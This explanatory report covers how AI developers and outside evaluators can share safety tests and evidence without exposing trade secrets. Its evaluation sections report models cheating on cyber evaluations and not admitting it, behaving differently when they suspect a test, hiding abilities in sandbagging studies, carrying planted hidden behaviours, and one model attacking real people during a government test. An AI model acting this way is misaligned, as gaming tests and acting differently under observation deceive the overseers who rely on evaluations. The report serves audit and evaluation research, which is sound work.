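# Sharing AI safety tools and evidence while protecting trade secrets from foreign theft

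## What is shared, what is secret and how it can be taken

Developers, the companies and institutes that build AI models, test them for dangerous behaviour and often have good reason to share the tests and results. They also hold know-how that competitors and foreign governments want. Sharing AI safety tools and evidence can expose these trade secrets, because an explanation of why a model is safe can easily reveal how it was built. Outside evaluators test the models or review the developer's case for their safety. Governments write the rules and sometimes run their own tests.

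### What people share, and why

Safety tooling is the software and data that people use to test, monitor or restrain AI models. A typical example is a test runner, which feeds a model a long list of questions and records the answers. Tooling also includes the questions, the graders that score the answers, and the filters that block harmful requests once the public can use the model. Safety evidence is what a developer or evaluator offers to show that a model's risk is acceptable. It consists of test results, records of how the model behaved, and arguments based on them. Its fullest form is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with the evidence for each step.

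Developers who share test questions can compare their models' risks. If two developers use different questions to test whether their models can help with a cyberattack, nobody can say which model is more dangerous. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reported on a workshop where experts asked for standardised evaluation practices and legal protection for evaluators. Sharing also spares teams from writing their own questions about biology or hacking, since writing good ones requires scarce specialists.

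The strongest reason for sharing is that it lets outsiders check developers' claims. Developers that evaluate their own work have an interest in the result, and outsiders currently have little to check it with. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that developers have and outsiders mostly lack, including the model, the data, internal documents, usage logs and the infrastructure for analysing any of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. It accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information, but adds that doing so makes independent study harder.

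### What a developer wants to keep

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any kind of technical or business information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction, treats actual secrecy as a separate element and notes that facts an employee has merely memorised can qualify.

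Both conditions matter to anyone who shares. A developer that shares a document carelessly weakens its claim to have taken reasonable measures, and once it publishes the document, the contents are no longer secret. The second condition also excludes a good deal of information. A poor test score may embarrass a developer, but it is hard to call the score a trade secret unless a competitor could profit from knowing it.

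The most obvious thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, explains how stealing know-how differs from stealing weights. Someone who copies the weights can run the model at once, without doing any research. A stolen training method can't be run, but a thief who also has the necessary chips, data and engineers can apply it to one generation of models after another. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

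Know-how covers the architecture (the internal structure of the network), training methods, and the procedures that determine how a finished model uses computing power to produce an answer. Developers used to publish more of this. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in its technical report but omitted GPT-4's from the later report, citing "the competitive landscape".

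Training data is expensive to collect and may contain personal information that privacy law forbids a developer to share. Bucknall and colleagues add a less respectable motive for secrecy, which is that hidden data makes a developer harder to sue for copyright infringement. That motive has nothing to do with foreign theft, so when a developer cites trade secrets in refusing to share data, others might fairly ask which motive it has.

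Deciding whether to share details of safeguards is difficult because safety claims are often about those safeguards, but developers have two good reasons to keep the details secret. An attacker who knows how a filter works can get round it more easily, and a competitor can copy a good one.

The size of a secret also affects how easily it leaks. A file of model weights would not end up in a safety report by accident, but a training trick may fit in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. Participants in their workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

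### Four routes of loss

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 techniques for acquiring know-how without permission, in nine categories. They drew on the judgement of 20 experts, so their ratings reflect what specialists think is feasible, not how many thefts have happened. Four routes matter most for someone deciding what to share.

Insiders can leak secrets by copying files or by talking. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than two thousand pages about the company's AI computing systems to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage counts, but seven trade secret convictions stand, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* In another case, the developer xAI alleged that one of its former engineers had disclosed training techniques in a recruiting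 presentation at OpenAI. A judge dismissed xAI's claim against OpenAI in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026). RAND's experts worried most about risks from insiders, including staff who say too much at conferences without meaning any harm.

Intruders can steal a developer's secrets by breaking into its own network or that of a company it works with. Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach in the spring of 2026. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a piece of third-party software, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Hackers claimed to have taken more than four terabytes, a figure Mercor had not validated when TechRepublic published *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. An evaluator that keeps a developer's documents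 on its own machines is in much the same position as Mercor.

A rival can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. The rival needs an account and time, but doesn't have to break in. Answers can also reveal design details. Some services show the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, and Bucknall and colleagues cite an attack that used these probabilities to work out the width of the network's internal layers. Evaluators want the same probabilities because they can then get reliable test results with fewer repeat runs.

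Lastly, the owner can publish secrets by accident. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update of its programming tool Claude Code that included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the original source code, more than 500,000 lines. The company blamed "human error", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accidentally publishes Claude Code source code for anyone to find*. The file exposed the tool's security mechanisms but no model weights. Within hours other programmers had made about 1,900 copies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026). An earlier version had leaked in the same way in February 2025. A developer could make the same mistake with software and documents it means to share.

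Giving an outside evaluator deep access increases the risk of theft by several of these routes. More people can copy the material or talk about it, more machines hold it, and more of the model's output leaves the company. A developer that hesitates to grant such access may be hiding something, or may just be concerned about theft.

### The mutual privacy problem

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their test questions secret. If the questions end up in a model's training data, a good score no longer shows that the model can do anything new, so evaluators keep a held-out test set that developers never see. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may be dangerous in themselves. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) adds that an auditing firm could treat its test questions as intellectual property and earn its income from them.

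Even the scoring method may need protection. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars detected the conditions of the official test, such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the emission controls worked when those conditions were absent. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure precisely. An AI developer would find it easier to game a test, since it usually knows when one is under way and controls the system throughout.

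So each party wants to hide something and wants to see something. Bucknall and colleagues put this in set notation. Call the developer M (for "model owner") and the evaluator E. The developer knows a body of information I_M, and the evaluator knows I_E; the two may share some common knowledge. Each also has two smaller sets:

- P_M, the private set of the developer, is the part of I_M that it wants to keep from the evaluator. P_E is the part of I_E that the evaluator wants to keep from the developer.
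- R_E, the required set of the evaluator, is the part of I_M that the evaluator may demand in order to do its work. R_M is the part of I_E that the developer may demand in return.

A privacy problem exists when one party requires something that the other wants to hide, that is, when P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M has something in it. A mutual privacy problem exists when both do:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

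(The paper's verbal description of the first overlap swaps the two parties, but the formula is right.) "Information" here includes facts, models, datasets, knowledge of what the other party is doing, and assurances, such as the assurance that a secret has stayed secret.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a model could help someone attack a power grid. The version on sale refuses such requests, so testing it would mostly measure the refusals. The evaluator therefore asks for a version without safeguards, which the developer guards closely because it would help anyone who got hold of it. The evaluator also will not share its test questions with the developer, because they describe real weaknesses in real equipment.

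The developer needs assurance that the testers are staying within the agreed bounds and protecting what they have seen, which is a reasonable request when the model is unguarded. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the session, but a record of the session contains the testers' questions. As Bucknall and colleagues concede, the developer does not need to read those questions for their own sake.

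| Set | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| P_M: the developer hides | The model without safeguards; its weights and architecture |
| R_E: the evaluator requires | The model without safeguards; confirmation of which version it is |
| P_E: the evaluator hides | The questions; the scoring method; any record of the session that shows them |
| R_M: the developer requires | A record of the session; assurance about the evaluator's security |

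The model without safeguards appears in both of the first two rows, and the session record appears in both of the last two.

Where an evaluation runs determines whether the evaluator has to expose its test questions or the developer its model weights. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read every question, and the evaluator has to trust a promise that nobody is keeping logs. Because of that risk, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully held-out one. Running the evaluation on the evaluator's machines protects the questions but requires the developer to hand over the weights. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote in early 2025, evaluations were voluntary and mostly ran on the developer's servers, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's terms could refuse to take part. They warned that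 a badly drafted legal duty could give evaluators too much leverage and put the models at risk.

The notation is useful partly because it shows where there is no conflict. An evaluator needs to know that the model it tested is the model on sale. An arbitrary serial number for each version would help confirm this without revealing anything about the design, so it can be in R_E without being in P_M.

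One objection to evaluators keeping their methods private is that others can't judge the quality of their tests. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for these evaluators, with more openness where the subject is less sensitive. Another objection is that secrecy makes the tests worse. After an audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get most of the benefit of such help from deeper access to the model, though they would have to rediscover some things the developer already knew. This is only a partial answer, because the developer would need to know less about the evaluator's methods, but the evaluator would need more access to what the developer may want to keep secret.

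A neutral third party that sees both the model and the questions could report the result to each side. But both sides would then have to trust a party that knows more than either of them. *Exploring Relevance of Data Privacy Enhancing Tech for AI Gov Use Cases* calls this the recursive oversight problem, in which each new overseer of information could also misuse it. An intermediary may still be the best choice in some cases, but it adds another party that knows the secret. It is harder to determine when someone can check a safety claim without learning how the developer built the system.

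## Deciding which safety claims can be checked without the design

Outsiders can check some safety claims without learning how the developer built the system, but not others. A developer might report that its model scored 12% on a hacking test and that the company removed virology papers from the training data. An outsider could check the score with little more than a user account, but could hardly begin to check the removal without access to the company's internal records. Before deciding what to hold back, a developer has to split its safety case into separate claims and work out what a checker would need to see for each.

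### How a safety case fits together

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers and hospitals now use them too, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common layout with three parts: claims, arguments and evidence. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept, the evidence is what it can show them, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two.

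A developer might claim that its model can't give meaningful help with a new kind of cyberattack. Nobody can test every possible attack, so the developer breaks the claim into smaller ones. These might be that the model fails a set of practice hacking tasks, that real attacks are at least as hard as those tasks, and that the testers tried hard enough to bring out whatever skill the model has. Test scores are evidence that the model fails the practice tasks, but deciding whether real attacks are at least as hard takes expert judgement, and a reader can't assess the testers' effort without a record of their methods.

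Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for presenting evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack without an argument linking that evidence to the claim. Such an argument seldom reveals much about the design, so a developer that omits it gains little secrecy and leaves readers unsure why the evidence matters.

Their larger complaint is that AI safety cases mostly defend a finished model by arguing that tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but they also justify the decisions they made throughout development. If AI developers did the same, their safety cases would have to cover training decisions, which are the know-how they most want to keep secret. Their current safety cases are weaker but much easier to show to outsiders.

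### Five kinds of claim

Black-box access lets an evaluator send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to the code, data and documents from development.

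| Claim | What a checker needs to see | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| A score on a fixed test | Answers, transcripts, test settings, a version number | Any evaluator |
| The absence of a behaviour | Answers, for inputs like those tested; internal workings or fine-tuning, for confidence beyond them | Any evaluator for the answers; a vetted one for the rest |
| The strength of safeguards | Results from the model with and without them | A government institute or vetted evaluator |
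| A fact about training | Training data, logs, records of computing use | An auditor under contract, or a regulator |
| An internal mechanism | Activations, and the method for interpreting them | A vetted evaluator that cannot copy the weights |

Checking a test score requires the least information about the design, but the score alone can mislead. The UK government's AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and some probed the evaluation software. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, fewer than half of their answers both described the cheating and called it wrong.

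A score obtained this way overstates the model's ability, and a checker would need the transcripts to detect that. But transcripts contain the test questions, and a rival could use long records of a model's reasoning for distillation. A sensible compromise is for the evaluator to keep the transcripts private and publish the score with the number of runs it discarded.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

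Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p = 0.1%. A higher failure rate would make the result even less likely, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the general formula. To have at least a 1 − η chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate ε, an evaluator needs m trials, where

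m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, m is 2,996.

This calculation requires no information about the design. The evaluator needs the answers, a reliable way to recognise a failure, and assurance that the tested model is the one being sold. The trials must be independent, so 100 questions each asked in 30 slightly different ways would not count as 3,000 trials. Even within this bound, a service that handles a million requests a day could fail almost a thousand times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

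More seriously, the bound covers only inputs like those in the test. Srivastava gives the example of someone in a snowy region who buys a self-driving car that was seldom tested in snow. Suppose a model fails every time it sees a certain kind of input, which is drawn at a rate of one in 100,000 in testing but makes up one in ten inputs in real use. There is a 97% chance that 3,000 trials will include no such input, so the evaluator will probably report a failure rate below 0.1% when the real one is 10%.

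Cleverer analysis of the same answers wouldn't help. Srivastava proves that any estimate made from them has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

where L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between triggering and ordinary inputs. With L = 1, the error in this example is at least 2.4 percentage points, or 24 times the bound that the evaluator reported.

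The proof assumes that the evaluator has no access to inputs from real use. A developer can provide some of this access by letting the evaluator test the model on a sample of those inputs, which raises privacy problems but reveals nothing about the design.

A sample of real requests may not help if the model can tell that someone is testing it. In a joint experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, edited the o3 model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages in which the model suspected a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports these figures and points out that standard black-box access doesn't allow this kind of editing.

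Reading the model's reasoning is not enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. So an evaluator trying to confirm that a behaviour is absent may start with only the model's answers and end up asking for its activations.

A bad test result can be as hard to interpret from outside as a clean one, because a model that suspects a test doesn't always behave better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a UK government cyber test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking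 would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

### Safeguards, training and internal mechanism

A model may give no help with chemical weapons because it knows little chemistry, or because it knows a lot and refuses. The answers look much the same until someone gets past the refusals. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore want developers to report test results from before and after adding safeguards.

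The researchers illustrated the point with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to get past the filters, then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be weapon-maker might send. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the mild questions correctly. Anyone who saw only the refusals would have rated o1 and Gemini about equally safe, although a thief with o1's weights would have had the more knowledgeable model. Mild questions are a rough substitute for testing a model without safeguards, but the comparison shows that refusal rates alone don't measure how much a model knows.

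To make the comparison properly, an evaluator needs a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, but not a description of how they work. Developers sometimes provide such versions. In July 2026 the UK institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the companies' real-time filters disabled, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Few evaluators could be trusted with an unguarded model, so most readers will depend on a summary. If the summary only calls the remaining risk acceptable, they can't tell how much of the safety depends on the filters or how hard the testers tried to break them. Including the scores with and without the filters, and the hours spent attacking them, would tell readers most of this while revealing little that is secret.

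These results go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that relaxing a filter threshold or adding a tool can change the risk even when the model stays the same. Feakins and colleagues likewise argue that, in established practice, safety work continues until the system goes out of service. They are disputing Bowen and colleagues' suggestion that, under British military standards, a developer could stop testing once it had one compelling safety case.

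Claims about training are much harder to check from answers. A model that recites a document has probably trained on it, but a model that doesn't recite it may have trained on it too. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and they differ sharply in how auditors would check facts about training:

- At the lowest level, which takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000, the auditor largely accepts the developer's statements.
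- With moderate assurance, the auditor spends months on the work and sees samples of the logs and subsets of the data. It could still miss an undisclosed training run.
- High assurance takes years and gives the auditor the training data, along with cryptographic records that account for the computing power.
- The highest level adds hardware checks and unannounced inspections, because the auditor assumes that the developer may be actively cheating. It could serve to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

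The two upper levels might cost several million dollars a year, and the technology for them is unfinished. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data as an unsolved problem. Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually let a developer prove a fact about its data without revealing the data. For now, a reader who gets only a summary has to trust the developer, who may not know everything the data contains. Casper and colleagues mention researchers who were able to find overlooked child-abuse material in widely used training datasets because they had the data.

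Checking a claim about a model's internal mechanism requires access to the model's workings. For example, Casper and colleagues observe that black-box tests for whether a model panders to its users' politics can only accumulate examples in which it doesn't. An auditor would have stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, because the model would then have nothing to base the pandering on. The auditor could run this analysis on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights.

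A summary of a safety audit can be hard to use. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readouts of the model's internal state connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers learn that the awareness is common, but can't work out how far to discount the safety results without the transcripts and the model.

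### Is black-box access enough?

Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated in 2024 and argued the opposite. A finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Testers who see only outputs can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. Testers with access to gradients can search for harmful inputs systematically, and some of the most effective attacks on closed models at the time were developed on open ones. Fine-tuning can also revive abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

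*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs and stresses its advantages: the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, the same method works on any design, and the developer takes less risk. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

Later experiments partly support both sides. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and another team try to identify which ones did. The models' answers alone did not reliably reveal the hidden abilities. Probes that read the activations did better but raised false alarms. Further training on a correct example helped most, but it also improved some models that were not hiding abilities, which made it harder to pick out those that were.

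In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from examining a model's internals. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and set an AI agent to investigate them. The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. It did best, at 58.0%, with a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue. No white-box tool did as well, and one that pushed the model's activations towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. But the black-box gains largely disappeared on models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and then had the tougher training against confessing.

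Fine-tuning again looks promising in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). Its method worked on all seven AuditBench models in the trial, but these were the only seven of 13 that had clearly shown their planted behaviour in a preliminary check, so the method may do worse on subtler cases.

Casper and colleagues were right about what black-box testing can't guarantee, but a given white-box tool won't necessarily find more. Developers could start with access that is useful and exposes little. The best tool in AuditBench needed only the ability to send the model raw text outside the usual chat format, which a developer can allow without revealing any weights. Developers could next offer fine-tuning through a controlled interface, because the evidence for it is better than the evidence for reading activations.

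### Whether disclosure helps the wrong people

The argument against going further is that disclosure helps attackers and rivals more than checkers. A checker has to understand much of the system before drawing a conclusion, while an attacker needs only one weakness and a rival only one good idea. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) favours deeper access but concedes that an evaluator that can fine-tune a model and examine its filters learns how to get round those filters, and that one working for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them.

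Security engineers have long debated whether secrecy protects a system from attackers. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy captured it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to secrecy as the main defence because it creates false confidence and keeps away outsiders who might find the flaws. Their objection is a good reason to distrust a filter that works only while its design is secret. It doesn't address the worry about rivals, because a training method loses its value as a secret once it is disclosed, however secure the model is.

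Casper and colleagues answer the objection about rivals by saying that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since developers regularly recruit from one another. They also note that financial auditors see confidential records under strict contracts and professional rules. The objection is much stronger against publishing the design than against sharing it only with a few people, such as reviewers who read unredacted reports, or with software in a secure enclave. Apollo Research holds that white-box access is compatible with protecting intellectual property, but leaves the technical details for researchers to work out. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and the risks manageable, but add that privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

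A developer that won't show its design can also make a narrower safety claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a sample conclusion for its lowest level of assurance, in which the auditor reports that three weeks of testing through the model's programming interface produced no evidence that the model could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The model's answers alone can support that conclusion but can't show that the model is safe, so a developer that wants to make the broader claim should expect requests for its training records and access to the model's internal workings.

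## Sorting a safety tool into parts to publish and parts to hold back

A developer or evaluator can share only part of a testing tool. The test runner is easy to separate from the questions, and the grader is separate from both. The runner can be published with very little harm to its owner, but publishing the questions can make them useless for testing.

| Part | What publication gains | What a rival or attacker gains | Usual choice |
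|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | Comparable results, outside review, shared upkeep | Some engineering time | Publish |
| Test questions | Others can judge and repeat the test | Material to train on; in some fields, dangerous knowledge | Publish a sample |
| Grader | Others can find its errors and biases | A target to train against | Publish the method, keep the answers to private questions |
| Techniques for drawing out full ability | Readers can tell a weak model from a weak attempt | Ways to improve its own products | Publish standard methods and the effort spent |
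| Safeguard filters and thresholds | Others can look for gaps | A chance to rehearse attacks unobserved | Publish error rates, show the rest under supervision |
| Raw transcripts | Others can catch cheating and misgrading | The questions, and answers for distillation | Publish excerpts, or full records for public questions only |

### What Kerckhoffs's principle covers

Kerckhoffs's rule for ciphers, in its modern form, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Hall and colleagues also give Claude Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system being used". Many people handle a cipher machine, and sooner or later one of them will lose it or sell it. If the design was the secret, the army then has to replace every machine, but if only the key was secret, it can change the key overnight. Under this rule, designers should assume that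 the enemy already has the design, but no one is obliged to publish it.

A developer that has read all the code of a runner, the program that gives a model its test questions, still can't use it to raise the model's score as long as the evaluator stores the questions and passwords elsewhere. However, if the runner wraps every question in the same stock phrases, a model may learn to recognise a test, so evaluators should be able to change that wording.

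Test questions are more like the key, because the test fails once the developer knows them, but they are harder to replace and to keep secret. A computer can generate a new cipher key instantly, while a specialist has to write a good virology question. Evaluators also have to show each question to the model, often on the developer's own servers. Some evaluators still prepare replacements. *AILuminate* (2025) describes reserve prompts that MLCommons, an industry consortium, wrote and can rotate into its official safety test. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has 672 reserve questions in case the held-out ones leak.

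### Inspect, an open runner

The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released its testing software Inspect on 10 May 2024. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the institute was the first state-backed body to lead the development of such a platform and release it for wider use. Inspect's MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. In *Case study*, Allaire (2024), the lead developer, writes that opening Inspect lets outsiders review the methods and contributors improve them, and helps the institute influence the standards other organisations follow.

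Publishing Inspect saves competitors some work, which was largely the purpose. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research dropped its own testing software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect already had tools that Apollo would have needed months to write. METR, another evaluator, built its cloud testing platform on Inspect, and other governments' institutes have adopted Inspect too. More than 240 people have contributed code. The package was still officially in beta when UK AISI released *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September.

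UK AISI's *Inspect* page lists components for prompting, tool use, long conversations and grading by another model. New techniques for drawing out a model's abilities can come in separate packages, so a team can combine the public test runner with private questions and methods. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests for open benchmarks, whose questions are already public. With its Engineering Playbook, the institute also released methods for isolating untrusted code and managing calls to model providers. It opened this infrastructure only "where we can", and its announcement doesn't list what it kept back.

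Open packages can also be tampered with. An attacker who takes over a contributor's account can slip hostile code into an update, and evaluators will run it on machines that hold private questions and have access to unreleased models. The Mercor breach, in which attackers got in through LiteLLM, showed how much damage a third-party package can do. The standard defense is to publish signed releases that others can review. Maintainers sign each release with a private key, and users check the signature before installing it. A valid signature shows that the release came from the holder of the key and hasn't been altered since, but someone still has to read the changes to establish that the code is harmless. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people actually study it and developers fix bugs promptly. An evaluator can reduce the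 risk by staying on a version it has reviewed instead of installing every update automatically.

### Why published questions stop working

Test-set contamination is the leak of test questions into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an unusually direct test for it. The researchers gave four public base models (which have had only their initial training) a few solved examples and one new question. They let each model keep writing after its answer, then compared the output with the rest of the test set.

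Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA with their answers. In one case it reproduced four problems in their original order, including a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. These figures include only complete matches that appeared nowhere in the input, so ERNIE's result is hard to explain unless it was trained on the test. With no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four models. That adjustment is probably too harsh, since the model could have solved some of those questions without having memorized them.

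Most contamination is harder to detect. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried several detection methods on OLMo 2, a model whose later training is known to have included an arithmetic benchmark's practice questions but not its test questions. None of the methods could reliably tell the two sets apart. *CleanScore* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on public questions with its accuracy on reworded versions, which requires only the model's answers. But a model that has learned the content may do equally well on both, so a clean result is only weak evidence against contamination. An evaluator that publishes all its questions therefore can't count on catching a developer that trains on them.

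*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that keeping test questions private addresses only one. Another kind arises during the test run, so nobody can certify that a benchmark is free of it at release.

### Project Moonshot, a partial release

Singapore's Project Moonshot combines ready-made tests with tools for attacking a model by hand or automatically. It was released as an open beta on 31 May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* page lists the toolkit's licence as Apache 2.0, which is also permissive. In February 2026, the page still described version 0.7.6 as a beta. The foundation keeps the test data in a separate repository from the code.

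Much of Moonshot's safety testing relies on AILuminate. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* list about 1,000 AILuminate prompts, usually 100 for each hazard. MLCommons has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones. It published a tenth of the practice prompts and provides the rest on request, but keeps the official prompts confidential. A company can therefore use Moonshot to look for problems in its product but can't work out its official AILuminate grade.

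Other gaps have different causes. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends several tests that weren't in Moonshot in January 2026. IMDA was still developing its tests on Singaporean law and on content harmful in Singapore. The security company Lakera supplied its test of prompt attacks only on request, and MLCommons had published early results from a jailbreak test without releasing the test. IMDA recommends no standard test for leaks of sensitive data because each company has different data to protect.

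### How many questions to publish

A public sample of questions lets others judge a test's quality. It can also expose a developer that trains on the sample, because a model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones. The evaluator has to know how large a gap in scores could arise by chance.

Take a suite of 1,000 questions on which a model scores about 60%. The evaluator picks n questions at random to publish and keeps the other 1,000 − n. For a model that has seen neither part, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

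SE = √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/(1,000 − n)) ]

where p is 0.6. Chance alone produces a gap larger than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, only about 5% of the time.

- With 100 public questions, SE = √[0.24 × (1/100 + 1/900)] = 5.2 percentage points, so the gap must exceed about 10 points.
- With 300, SE = √[0.24 × (1/300 + 1/700)] = 3.4 points, and the threshold falls to about 7.
- With 500, it is about 6.

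A 10-point rise takes a lot of cheating, because the model would ordinarily fail 40% of the public questions and would have to learn the answers to a quarter of those. Even then, the measured gap would cross the threshold only about half the time, because chance can also shrink it. The evaluator has an 80% chance of catching the training if the true rise is about 14 points with 100 public questions, or about 9 with 300. Publishing 500 instead of 300 improves detection little and uses up another 200 questions.

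*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) randomly split 1,000 tasks involving external software into two halves and published one, so that models could be monitored for contamination. But even a random split can leave the public half slightly easier for every model. Before accusing a developer of contamination, an evaluator should check whether other developers' models show a similar gap between the halves.

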